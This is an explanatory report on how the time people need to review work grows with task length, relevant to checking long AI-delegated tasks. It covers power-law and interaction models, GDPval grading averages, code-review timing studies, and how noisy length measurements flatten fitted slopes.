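# Study designs for estimating how review time grows with task length

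## What is the exponent, and why does its value matter?

The review-time exponent is a number that describes how the time a person needs to check a piece of work grows with the work's length. An editor may need twice as long to check a 20-page report as a 10-page one. She may need less than that because she has to learn the subject only once, or more because she has to check that page 18 agrees with page 3. Software engineers face the same question in code review, where one programmer reads another's changes before they go into a shared program. AI systems that work unattended on long tasks have made the question more pressing. Someone who gives such a system a week of work still has to decide whether to accept the result, and the expert time this takes may limit how much work people can safely delegate.

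### Review time, task length and the power law

Review time, written T, is the time a person spends actively judging a finished piece of work. It excludes time the work waits in a queue and time spent fixing problems the reviewer found. Task length, written L, is the time a skilled person would need to do the task unaided. If an AI system finishes in twenty minutes what would take a skilled programmer a day, the task length is still a day.

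Measuring L is laborious. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does it. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. These people are new to each task, so the lengths probably overstate what someone already familiar with the project would need. METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on one another, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule excludes the one kind of long work for which the exponent would be easy to guess, because a reviewer could check independent problems one after another, spending about the same time on each.

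The simplest formula linking the two quantities is a power law,

T = kL^β

in which k is the review time for a task of one unit (one hour, say) and β is the exponent. Doubling the length multiplies the review time by 2^β. At β = 1 that factor is 2, and growth is linear. At β = 0.7 it is about 1.62, which makes the growth sublinear, and at β = 1.2 it is about 2.30, which makes it superlinear.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

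ln T = ln k + β ln L

β is the slope of a plot of ln T against ln L. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to review and a 16-hour task takes two hours. Review time rises 8-fold while task length rises 16-fold, so β is ln 8 / ln 16 = 0.75. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect β, and neither do the units of time, though the units do affect k.

Real reviews scatter around the line, and the usual way to find a slope among scattered points is least squares. Write x for ln L and y for ln T. The method picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between line and points as small as possible, and the slope of that line is

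β̂ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where the bars mark averages and the hat marks an estimate. Each review counts in proportion to its distance from the average log length, so the shortest and longest tasks in a sample pull hardest on the result.

A fitted exponent can be close to the truth on average and still be nearly useless for predicting any single case. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) fitted power laws in log space to the running times of bounded model checkers, tools that search for a way to make a program misbehave within a limited number of steps. Running time grew slightly faster than linearly with the lines of code covered, but R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, was only 0.27. The paper suggests loops and the properties under test as possible further predictors. Because these are machine running times, the exponent can't be applied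 to human reviewers, but it is reasonable to expect wide scatter in their review times too.

There is reason to think people's review times would scatter at least as much. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on checking AI contributions to research, argues that one cannot infer the gap between generating and evaluating a contribution from its length. Evaluation time depends on the contribution's novelty, the available evidence, the researcher's expertise and the consequences of relying on the result. In the power law, these differences make k vary from one piece of work to the next. They don't bias the estimated slope if they are unrelated to length, but that is a strong assumption.

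### How much expert time hangs on the value

Suppose a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to review. The table extends that single invented figure to longer tasks under three exponents.

| Task length | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 hours | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 27 hours | 2.5 hours | 6.8 hours | 13 hours |
| 160 hours | 9 hours | 40 hours | 110 hours |

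A 160-hour task is about four working weeks. One expert can review it in little more than a day if the exponent is 0.7, but needs nearly three working weeks if it is 1.2, or 69% of the time the task would take by hand. At an exponent of 1.2, reviewing a 1,024-hour task takes as long as doing it. For a two-hour task, the three columns are within ten minutes of each other, which is much less than the usual difference between a fast reviewer and a slow one. An error of only 0.1 in the exponent would be hard to notice in a sample of short tasks, but it changes the 160-hour forecast by a factor of 1.66.

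The task lengths in the longer rows are no longer hypothetical for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach 160 hours in roughly nine months.

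A horizon of 27 hours also means that the model fails about half the tasks of that length, and a person or a program has to identify which ones. METR can do this with little effort because it builds its time-horizon tasks with success criteria that a program can evaluate. Much professional work has no such criteria, so a reviewer has to spend hours finding out whether the model succeeded. Automatic scoring also yields no human review times, so measurements of this kind provide a lot of information about L and very little about T.

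The time people have for review limits the length of the tasks they can check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds this limit into a formal economic model, with a finite stock of human time and a budget that the cost of verifying a task must not exceed. Under the power law, B hours of review are enough for tasks up to (B/k)^(1/β) hours long. With the same invented k of a quarter of an hour and eight hours of review, the longest task an expert can check is about 141 hours at β = 0.7, 32 hours at β = 1 and 18 hours at β = 1.2.

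### Three accounts of what a reviewer does

The power law is a convenient summary, but it doesn't describe what a reviewer does. Three other formulas are based on the reviewer's activity. They give different exponents, and not all of them give a single one.

The linear model, T = bL, assumes that a reviewer goes through the work piece by piece and spends the same time b on each unit of length. It is the natural default, and researchers sometimes adopt it without arguing for it. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) studies when a person should check on an AI agent that is writing a related-work section or building a web page, and measures the effort of each review by the length of the working deliverable. This is a sensible way to compare review schedules, but it fixes the exponent at 1 in advance, at least when length means length of text.

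The fixed-cost model, T = a + bL, adds a start-up time a. Before judging any code, a reviewer has to read the request, find out what the change is for and learn enough of the surrounding program to follow it. Some of this preparation takes as long for a ten-line change as for a thousand-line one. Start-up time therefore makes up a large share of the total review time for short tasks and very little of it for long ones.

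The interaction model, T = a + bL + cL², adds the cost of checking parts against each other. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer of code must reconstruct behaviour across files and judge interactions that no executable check covers. If a piece of work has n parts, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts: 45 pairs for ten parts, 190 for twenty. Suppose each part takes m minutes to produce, so that n = L/m, and each pair costs q minutes to check. The total for pairs is then

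qL²/(2m²) − qL/(2m)

The first term is the cL² of the model, with c = q/(2m²), and the second is a small correction to b.

How plausible the squared term is depends on how many pairs of parts need to be checked against each other. In a well-organized program, most parts are unrelated to most others. If each part interacts with only a few others, even as the program grows, the number of pairs to check grows in proportion to length, and the time spent checking them is included in the linear coefficient b. The squared term applies to work in which a later part can contradict any earlier one, as is probably true of long legal contracts and proofs with many lemmas.

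Review time could also grow superlinearly for a reason that doesn't involve pairs. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, a 2026 paper on delegating research to AI agents, argues that the effort of reconstructing an artefact's reasoning grows with both its length and its depth of inference, because a verifier who skips levels can miss errors that compound. If longer work also involves deeper inference, the two effects multiply. Like the argument from pairs, this is a reason to expect an exponent above 1, but it doesn't measure the exponent.

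### The local exponent

Under the last two models the growth rate changes with length, so it needs a definition that applies at a point. The local exponent is the percentage change in review time per one per cent change in task length, at a given length. In symbols it is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes:

local exponent = d ln T / d ln L = (L/T) × dT/dL

For the power law this equals β everywhere, and for the linear model it equals 1 everywhere. For the fixed-cost model it is

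bL / (a + bL)

which is simply the share of the review that is not start-up cost. It begins near 0 for very short tasks and climbs towards 1 without reaching it. For the interaction model it is

(bL + 2cL²) / (a + bL + cL²)

which also begins near 0 but climbs past 1 and towards 2.

To illustrate how wide that range is with invented values, let L be in minutes, with a = 20 minutes, b = 0.2 and c = 0.0001 per minute. This c looks negligible, and corresponds to about 11 seconds of checking for each pair of half-hour parts.

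| Task length | Start-up (min) | Proportional part (min) | Cross-checking (min) | Review time (min) | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 | 6 | 0.1 | 26 | 0.24 |
| 8 hours | 20 | 96 | 23 | 139 | 1.02 |
| 40 hours | 20 | 480 | 576 | 1,076 | 1.52 |
| 160 hours | 20 | 1,920 | 9,216 | 11,156 | 1.82 |

The same reviewer, working the same way, shows sublinear, linear or superlinear growth in review time depending on task length. Setting the local exponent equal to 1 gives bL + 2cL² = a + bL + cL², which simplifies to a = cL². Growth is therefore locally linear exactly where start-up time equals cross-checking time, here at about 447 minutes, or seven and a half hours. Review also takes the least time per hour of work at that length, about 17 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for half-hour tasks and 27 for 40-hour tasks.

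A researcher who studied only tasks of about eight hours would find an exponent of 1.02 and might reasonably conclude that review time grows linearly with task length. Extrapolating from 8-hour to 160-hour tasks with that exponent predicts about 50 hours of review. The model that generated the data gives 186 hours, which is more than the time needed to do the task from scratch.

A similar curve appears in data on how difficult tasks are for AI. METR had assumed that this difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Difficulty rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although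 both are tenfold increases in task length. The finding is about how hard tasks are to do, not how long they take to review, but it is a good reason to check the shape of a log-log plot before quoting its slope.

### A slope of 0.69 from a constant hourly cost

The fixed-cost model causes a less obvious problem. With the same invented values, a = 20 minutes and b = 0.2, and no cross-checking, tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours take 32, 44, 68, 116 and 212 minutes to review. Each additional hour of work adds the same 12 minutes of review.

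A least-squares line through the logarithms of these five points has a slope of 0.69. The slope is below 1 because the fixed start-up time makes up 63% of the shortest review but only 9% of the longest. It is not evidence that checking gets more efficient as work gets longer, as it might if reviewers learned to skim or long work repeated itself. The local exponent rises from 0.38 at one hour to 0.91 at sixteen, and 0.69 is roughly an average over the lengths in the sample. With the same reviewer, five tasks spaced in the same way from 10 to 160 hours would give a slope of 0.95.

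This problem is hard to detect from the quality of the fit. The line fits the five noise-free points with an R² of 0.99, and in real data, scatter would hide the slight bend. But extrapolated to a 160-hour task, the line predicts 16 hours of review, while the model that produced the points gives 32.

With the cross-checking term restored at c = 0.0001, the slope over the same five lengths is 0.81, still below 1, even though a 160-hour task takes 186 hours to review in this model. So a sublinear slope on tasks of up to two working days is compatible with review time that stays linear at the margin, and even with review that eventually takes longer than the work. Distinguishing these possibilities requires either much longer tasks or an experiment that varies start-up time, length and cross-checking separately.

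### Liang's argument for linear growth

Perhaps theory could determine the exponent where short samples cannot. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human effort grows linearly with task size, however good the AI becomes.

Liang treats a task as a sequence of E small decisions and adds up four kinds of human effort: specifying what one wants, verifying the output, correcting errors, and splitting the task into pieces that an AI agent can handle. A fraction ν of the decisions is novel, in the sense that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person would want, and the person has to spell those out, at a cost proportional to νE. Verification grows with E because the output does, and because any meaningful check must inspect at least a fraction of it. For correction, Liang pictures the agent's small errors as a random walk, which drifts by an amount proportional to √E over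 E steps. To hold the drift within a fixed tolerance, the person has to step in at regular intervals, and the number of interventions is again proportional to E. Total effort H is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

where the three c's are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and decomposing.

This assumes that the decisions are roughly independent, that each is either novel or routine, with a constant share novel, that verification requires inspection, that the person knows at the outset what they want, and that the agent does not learn during the task.

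From these Liang concludes that there is no intermediate sublinear regime, such as growth in proportion to √E. Human effort is constant in task size if all four coefficients are zero, and linear if at least one is positive. Better agents reduce the coefficients but do not change the exponent. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, because a sum of terms that are each zero or proportional to E is itself zero or proportional to E.

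Liang calls the absence of a middle regime the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. If tasks are hierarchical, one high-level decision can settle many lower ones, and effort might grow a little more slowly than E. Liang thinks the framework is most likely to fail because the agent learns as it works. If that learning made the share of novel decisions fall in proportion to 1/t, specification effort would grow only as log E. Tests or formal proofs could also reduce verification effort to a constant, but total effort would still grow linearly because of specification.

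That last exception matters much more for review time than for Liang's H. Review time corresponds to the verification term alone, not the time spent on specification, so the case for β = 1 rests on the assumption that a reviewer must inspect a constant fraction of the work. Whether she must depends on what she wants to find out. If she wants to estimate the error rate, twenty randomly chosen parts tell her about as much in a long piece of work as in a short one, so her review time need not grow. If a single bad part can ruin the whole work, her chance of finding it with twenty checks is 20/n, where n is the number of parts. To keep that chance constant as n grows, she has to inspect a constant fraction, and review time again grows linearly.

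The assumption of independent decisions matters just as much in the other direction, because it rules out superlinear review from the start. Liang adds a term for every pair of people who must coordinate on a project, but none for pairs of decisions that must agree. The basic formula also has no start-up term, and E counts decisions, which are proportional to hours of skilled work only if long and short tasks contain about the same number of decisions per hour.

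Even taken at face value, the claim is about very large tasks. Liang also considers a variant in which routine decisions add a logarithmic term, H = νE + 2(1 − ν)log₂E + 0.05E. With 1% novelty, the local exponent of that formula is 0.46 at 100 decisions and 0.87 at 2,000. A measured exponent well below 1 on tasks of ordinary size would therefore not refute Liang, and one near 1 would do little to confirm the mechanism.

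Liang cites outside studies as consistent with the model, including a 2025 randomised trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. This result is relevant to the size of the coefficient because it compares work with and without AI. Estimating an exponent would require comparing short tasks with long ones.

The paper also reports simulations, with four settings of novelty and agent ability, task sizes from 10 to 5,000 decisions and 50 trials at each size. Regressing log H on log E gave exponents of 0.999, 1.004, 1.002 and 1.004. These are close to 1 because the program draws every decision independently, with the same probabilities and costs throughout the task. Expected effort per decision is therefore constant and can be calculated by hand. For the setting with 30% novelty, it is 0.30 for specification, 0.05 for verification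 and 0.49 for correction, a total of 0.84, compared with 0.841 in the simulation. The other three settings agree with hand calculation just as closely. Only random noise could have produced a slope far from 1, so the four exponents restate the program's assumptions rather than test them. Liang says that the simulations do not prove the model, and describes the scaling exponent as something that "our model assumes more than derives".

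## What have existing studies measured?

Estimating the exponent directly requires both the review time and the task length for each of many pieces of work. Nobody seems to have published such data for people checking the work of AI systems. The closest data are a pair of averages from OpenAI. Researchers who study code review have far larger samples, some with hundreds of thousands of reviews, but they mostly recorded how long a proposed change stayed open, not how long anybody spent reading it.

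### GDPval's two averages

GDPval is OpenAI's collection of professional tasks for comparing AI models with human experts. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report times for its 220 public tasks, which come from 44 occupations. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, and assessing a result takes 109 minutes, or 27% as long.

The two times were measured differently. The 404 minutes comes from experts' reports of how long the task had taken them in their own jobs, which others in the same occupation checked and corrected. The 109 minutes comes from software that monitored the graders as they worked, and OpenAI counted only the first time each grader saw a question. This second figure is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring active review time for AI work, although it isn't clear whether the software stopped counting when a grader took a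 break.

Grading for GDPval also differs from deciding whether to accept a piece of work, because a grader ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables and writes a detailed justification. Reading two deliverables takes longer than reading one, but judging which is better can be quicker than checking that either is correct. These differences push the average grading time in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel equally well for short and long tasks.

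The 109 minutes cover only first looks at a question, so they include all the time spent reading the request and its reference files. Patwardhan and colleagues note that review time falls as a professional gets used to a task. If OpenAI published the times for later looks at the same question, the difference between first and later looks would give a rough estimate of that reading time.

One ratio of averages cannot determine the exponent β, because the power law has two unknowns and the ratio gives only one equation. For any β, some k makes a 404-minute task take 109 minutes to review. These pairs of β and k predict different review times only at other task lengths, as this extrapolation to a 40-hour task shows.

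| Exponent | Review time for a 404-minute task | Review time for a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 109 minutes | 6.3 hours |
| 1 | 109 minutes | 10.8 hours |
| 1.2 | 109 minutes | 15.4 hours |

Even this treats the two averages as describing a single typical task, which is right only if review time is a straight-line function of length. Suppose a one-hour task takes k = 15 minutes to review and β is 0.7. Tasks of 1 and 25 hours then take 15 and 143 minutes to review, an average of 79, while a task of their average length, 13 hours, would take 90. This gap grows as the lengths become more unequal, and GDPval's lengths range from half an hour to 100 hours.

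The same limit applies to conclusions that others have drawn from the averages. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses them to calculate a cap on how much AI can speed up work. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, so an expert who reviews every draft can work at most 404/(4.5 + 109) = 3.56 times as fast as an unaided one, however good the drafts are. Lijo notes that the calculation uses grading time as a proxy for review time. The cap is also specific to GDPval's mix of tasks. For 40-hour tasks, ignoring generation time, it would be 6.3 if the exponent is 0.7 and 2.6 if it is 1.2.

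There is some doubt about the averages. The average of 404 minutes is 6.7 hours, but a table of task characteristics in the same paper gives a mean time of 9.49 hours and a median of 5 hours for the 220 tasks. With the larger mean, review time is 19% of working time instead of 27%.

Patwardhan and colleagues price doing and reviewing a task at each occupation's median wage, which comes to $361 for doing it and $86 for reviewing it. Divided by the hours spent, these costs are about $54 an hour for doing and $47 an hour for reviewing. The two rates would be equal if review took the same share of the work in every task, so review probably takes a smaller share in better-paid occupations. This may be because their tasks are longer, which would suggest an exponent below 1, or because their work is easier to check.

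OpenAI could answer much of this question with data it must already have. The longest task takes about 200 times as long as the shortest, a wide enough range to estimate a slope, and the paper already reports the models' win rates by task length. Comparing grading times for short and long tasks in the same way would give a rough first estimate of the exponent. But the public release contains only prompts and reference files, not times for individual tasks.

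### Datasets with half of the pair

Two later datasets come close to filling this gap. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 220 tasks to study how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. It reports new recorded times for experts working without AI, split into reading the prompt, using the source files, doing the task, and verification or quality review. One could regress the verification time on the rest, but the result would describe people checking their own work. They already know what the work is for and where its weak points are, so they would need almost no time to get oriented. They also tend to miss errors that come from their own misunderstandings, however long they look.

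Zeinali and colleagues also have records of other experts who did the tasks with an AI assistant. For each turn of the conversation, the records separate the expert's active time from the time spent waiting for the AI, as a study of review time would need to do. But the active time includes writing the next prompt and correcting mistakes as well as reading the AI's output, and the paper, which is about energy, doesn't fit an exponent to any of this data.

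*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark built from auditors' working papers, gives estimated completion times of two to twelve hours for human auditors, excluding review by a senior colleague. AI models carry out the benchmark's 45 review tasks. An audit firm would be a good place to collect both completion and review times, since senior auditors routinely review their juniors' work.

### What the clocks in code review record

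Code review has been the main source of data on review time and task size because the software that hosts it records the time of every event. Most platforms call a submitted set of changes a pull request. A reviewer comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it, and someone then merges it into the program. The timestamps show when each event happened, but not what the reviewer was doing in between.

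Elapsed time includes several things besides review. Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, divided about 570,000 reviews at the first response, the acceptance and the merge. On Phabricator, a review platform where someone has to start the merge by hand, they estimate that cutting the wait after acceptance could speed up reviews by 29–63%. They also list competing definitions of review time in the literature, which end at the last comment, the approval or the merge. They found that reviewers were more likely to accept the first version of a change if it was small.

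Waiting can hide almost any exponent. Suppose, with invented figures, that every change waits 17 hours for reasons unrelated to its size and that reading takes 0.3 minutes per line. A 20-line change needs 6 minutes of reading and a 200-line change needs 60, so active time has an exponent of exactly 1. The elapsed times are 17.1 and 18 hours, and their exponent is 0.02. In general, if the wait W doesn't depend on size,

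exponent of elapsed time = β × T / (T + W)

so the wait acts like an enormous start-up cost.

Elapsed time can give an exponent that is too high as well as one that is too low, so it does not supply a lower bound. If larger changes go through more rounds of correction, their elapsed time includes more of the author's repair work and a new wait for each round. Reviewers may also put off a large change until they have a free afternoon. Either effect can make elapsed time grow faster with size than reading time does.

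### Exponents between zero and two thirds

The best-known formula comes from an engineer at Athenian, which sold software that measures how development teams work. Athenian's *Should you enlarge your PRs?* analysed about 100,000 pull requests from clients' private repositories and found that the median review time was 8 minutes times the number of changed lines to the power 2/3. This formula gives a median of 37 minutes for a 10-line change, almost three hours for 100 lines and more than 13 hours for 1,000 lines.

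These review times usually run from the review request, or from the last revision before the first review, to the last review. They include nights and the time the author spends making corrections. The engineer points out that working hours cause faint stripes in the scatter plot, because a review is unlikely twelve hours after a change arrives. The formula is a least-squares fit to ten points, each the median of a tenth of the data. Taking medians removes nearly all the scatter before the fit. Only about 6% of the changes had more than 1,000 lines.

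In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) collected 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular open-source projects in ten programming languages. They concluded that size has no relationship to the time from creation to merge. Their evidence is a rank correlation of 0.26. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the larger of two changes always takes longer, and 0 would mean that size doesn't help predict which takes longer. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.37 in each of the ten languages, and between 0.13 and 0.30 in a further 401,790 reviews from two other platforms.

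Kudrjavets and colleagues found a positive correlation between change size and merge time in every language and on every platform they studied, so "no relationship" is a strong description of their result. They were asking whether programmers could get their code merged noticeably sooner by submitting smaller changes. A correlation of 0.26 is discouraging for that purpose because it leaves most of the variation in merge time unexplained, but it does not imply a slope of zero.

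Their figures give a rough slope. On logarithmic axes, the least-squares slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the times and divided by the spread of the sizes. Half of the changes had at most 22 lines and 90% had at most 381, a ratio of 17. Half merged within 18 hours and 90% within 318 hours, a ratio of 18. The two spreads are therefore similar, at least in the upper half of the data, so the slope should be near the correlation of 0.26. Doubling the size of a change would then go with about 20% more time to merge, compared with 59% in Athenian's formula. The two slopes differ, but by much less than the analyses' conclusions suggest. If the times were 2.6 times as spread out as the sizes, a correlation of 0.26 would give Athenian's exponent.

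The slope of review time against change size is close to zero in *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025), a study of an AI review tool at TATA 1mg, an Indian healthcare company. The company tested its own product on 721 pull requests over 30 days. One group got AI reviews and two control groups did not, so the controls show how human review time varied with size. The last column multiplies the paper's hours per line by the middle of each size class to give a rough total per change.

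| Lines changed | Hours per line, two control groups | Implied hours per change |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 21.2 and 20.3 | 530 and 510 |
| 51–100 | 2.6 and 4.1 | 200 and 310 |
| 101–200 | 2.0 and 3.0 | 300 and 450 |
| 201–500 | 0.6 and 1.3 | 200 and 450 |

Time per line falls steeply as changes get larger, and Khare and colleagues explain this by fixed costs such as switching attention to a new change. Some fixed cost surely exists, but it would have to be hundreds of hours per review to explain these results. A better explanation is that the measured time includes waiting, and that a few forgotten changes dominate the averages. The mean review time in the control groups was 240 and 278 hours, while the median was about 46 minutes. If total time hardly depends on size, time per line must fall roughly in inverse proportion to size, however reviewers work. The first class is the most distorted,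 since a one-line change left open for a week enters the average as 168 hours per line.

From the second class to the fourth, the implied exponent is 0.02 in one control group and 0.24 in the other. Khare and colleagues also report correlations between size and review time of no more than 0.1. But they removed the largest quarter and the smallest tenth of the changes before the analysis, and a narrower range of sizes makes any correlation harder to see.

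A fourth analysis includes changes that are still open, which the other three leave out. The open-source project Foreman, which makes server-management software, analysed 2,235 of its own pull requests with a Cox model. This method from medical statistics estimates how each factor raises or lowers the rate of an event, here merging, and can use cases in which the event hasn't happened yet. With size in lines as the only factor, 80% of 100-line changes merged within 26 days and 80% of 2,000-line changes within 142 days, which gives an exponent of 0.57 between those two sizes.

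| Source | What the clock recorded | Approximate exponent for lines |
|---|---|---|
| Athenian | Review request (or a nearby event) to last review; median | 0.67 |
| Foreman | Creation to merge; time by which 80% had merged | 0.57 |
| Kudrjavets and colleagues | Creation to merge; inferred from a rank correlation | 0.26 |
| Khare and colleagues | Review time including waiting; mean | 0.02 to 0.24 |

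The choice of start and end points for timing a review may explain some of the differences, but it can't explain all of them. Athenian stops timing at the last review, which excludes the wait before merging, so its exponent should be less diluted. But on the two platforms that record acceptance separately, Kudrjavets and colleagues found almost the same correlation with time to acceptance as with time to merge. For Mozilla, for example, the correlations are 0.28 and 0.30.

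The summary statistic probably matters more. Changes that someone forgot for a month can greatly raise a mean but have little effect on a median. Large changes that need several rounds of correction are likely to fall in the slow tail, where the 80% point lies. If waits are long and erratic for some changes and short for others, these statistics can have different slopes within a single dataset. The studies also cover different populations: paid teams with private code, volunteers on popular projects, and one company's engineers. Paid reviewers may have deadlines that volunteers lack.

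All four exponents are below 1, but none is based on active time, so they are weaker evidence that review time grows sublinearly than they seem. Constant waiting time would produce exponents below 1 even if reading time grew linearly or superlinearly.

### Lines, files and the sign of an interaction

Foreman's analysis also bears on whether checking parts against each other takes extra time. When the model included the number of files as well as the number of lines, the effect of lines shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Each additional file lowered the merging rate by 1.2% to 2.2%. This is roughly what one would expect under the interaction model, because a change spread over many files gives the reviewer more connections to follow. However, extra time per file without any cross-checking would explain the result equally well.

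In a follow-up, Foreman (2019) added a term for lines multiplied by files. Lines and files now both predicted slower merging, but the product's coefficient was negative (−0.00094). The delay from an additional line therefore shrinks as the number of files grows and reaches zero at about 18 files. Above that, additional lines predict faster merging.

At first sight this is evidence against the interaction model, in which one would expect lines and files to reinforce each other. But the factors in a Cox model multiply the merging rate, so the interaction is measured on a logarithmic scale, where signs can flip. Suppose that time depends on lines L and files F according to

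T = a + bL + fF + gLF

with a positive g, so that lines and files really do make each other more expensive. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction has the sign of ag − bf. With invented values of a = 20 minutes, b = 0.2 minutes per line, f = 5 minutes per file and g = 0.01, that is 0.2 − 1.0, which is negative. The extra cost is real, but the coefficient points the other way.

The data also include few large changes, which are the ones that matter here. About four in five of Foreman's changes had fewer than 100 lines and touched fewer than ten files, and only 36 touched more than 50 files. Many of the very broad changes may be mechanical, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. The Foreman study mentions a related case, in which counting files overstates the difficulty because the same 20-line edit is repeated in five files. Testing for cross-checking would require counting the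 parts that depend on each other, which line and file counts don't measure.

### From lines of code to hours of work

Even a perfect exponent for lines would not be β, because task length is measured in hours of skilled work. To convert one into the other, one has to know how programming time grows with the size of the program. If

effort = A × size^s

and review time grows as size to the power 2/3, then review time grows as effort to the power 2/(3s). With s = 0.9 the result is 0.74, and with s = 1.1 it is 0.61. For two forecasts that agree on a one-hour task, this difference makes the first nearly twice as large as the second at 160 hours.

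Researchers have tried for decades to estimate s. An exponent below 1 would mean economies of scale, with large programs taking less work per line than small ones, and an exponent above 1 would mean diseconomies, as one might expect if large teams spend more of their time coordinating. The question has the same form as the one about review, but researchers had better data for it because software companies often record the hours a project took. *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (Shape of Code, 2016) describes fitting this equation as a rite of passage for newcomers to the field over forty years.

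Studies disagree on whether software development has economies or diseconomies of scale. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, tried to reconcile the two views with a model that allows both increasing and decreasing returns to scale. The local exponent can then be below 1 for some projects and above 1 for others, as in the interaction model of review. Kitchenham (2002), in *The question of scale economies in software*, addressed why researchers cannot agree. Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011), in *Economies and diseconomies of scale in software development*, still found no consensus on which of the two exists in general.

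In *Interpretation Problems Related to the Use of Regression Models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham observe that many research studies report economies of scale, while several practitioners believe in diseconomies. They argue that violated regression assumptions could explain much of this disagreement, and they single out the choice between predicting effort from size and predicting size from effort.

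With the same data, regressing effort on program size can show an economy of scale while regressing size on effort shows a diseconomy. On logarithmic axes, the product of the two slopes equals the square of the correlation, which is below 1 unless every point lies exactly on a line. If the correlation is 0.9 and both quantities have the same spread, both slopes are 0.9. The first regression then implies that a program twice as large takes only 87% more effort, which is an economy of scale, while the second implies that twice the effort produces a program only 87% larger, which is a diseconomy.

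## How do noisy lengths and fitting choices change the estimate?

Swapping the two variables in a regression can change whether the result shows economies of scale, because least squares treats the horizontal variable as exact and every deviation from the line as error in the vertical one. In a study of review time, the horizontal variable is task length, which nobody can measure exactly. The estimated exponent would therefore be off even if every reviewer worked ideally and the tasks differed only in length.

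### Why errors in length flatten the slope

Let x be the true log length of a task and w = x + u the measured one, where u is the error. Review time follows the power law with some scatter e, so ln T = ln k + βx + e. In a large sample, the least-squares slope of ln T on w is their covariance divided by the variance of w. If the error u is unrelated to both x and e, it adds nothing to the covariance, which remains β Var(x). But it does add to the variance of w, so

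estimated slope = β × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

Suppose true log lengths have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the errors have one of 0.5, so a typical measured length is wrong by a factor of about 1.65. The attenuation factor, which is the true variance divided by the total variance, is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. A true exponent of 1 would be estimated as 0.8 and a true exponent of 1.2 as 0.96, so noise alone can make superlinear growth look slightly sublinear.

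The tasks with the longest measured lengths include many whose length was overestimated. Their review times reflect their true, shorter lengths, which pulls down the right-hand end of the line. Underestimated tasks push up the left-hand end, so the line is too flat. Collecting more reviews doesn't fix this, because the new tasks have the same errors. A wider range of lengths reduces the bias. With a spread of 2.0 instead of 1.0, the estimated slope is 0.94 times the true slope. Errors in review time that are unrelated to length make the slope less precise but don't bias it.

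The flattened slope of 0.8 gives the best prediction when a manager has only a rough guess at the length of a new task and the task comes from the same mix as the old ones, because a task with a very long guess is probably shorter than the guess. But extrapolating with 0.8 to tasks that really are much longer gives predictions that are too low. If the tasks in a sample centre on five hours, using 0.8 instead of 1 halves the predicted review time for a task that really takes 160 hours.

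Regressing log length on log review time and taking the reciprocal of the slope gives an upper limit on the exponent, β + Var(e)/(β Var(x)). The true exponent lies between this and the slope of log review time on log length. In the software example, where the correlation is 0.9 and the spreads are equal, the limits are 0.90 and 1.11. At a correlation of 0.5, the upper limit is four times the lower one, and the range is too wide to be useful.

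Noise in the measured lengths attenuates the slope when those lengths scatter around the true ones. If an experimenter instead builds tasks to a target length, the true lengths scatter around the target, and the slope isn't attenuated. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, comes close to this design. People worked on each problem for about eight hours, and their average score became the pass mark, so each problem's length is eight hours by construction.

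### The noise in human completion times

The size of these errors in practice is mostly unknown. Patwardhan and colleagues give quartiles of 2.38 and 10 hours for GDPval's 220 tasks, but warn that these self-reported times may be over- or underestimates. If the lengths are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the quartiles imply a standard deviation of about 1.06 in natural logs. This is the spread of measured lengths, so it includes the errors. An error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give an attenuation factor of 0.78. An error of 0.7, which means a typical mistake of a factor of two, would give 0.57.

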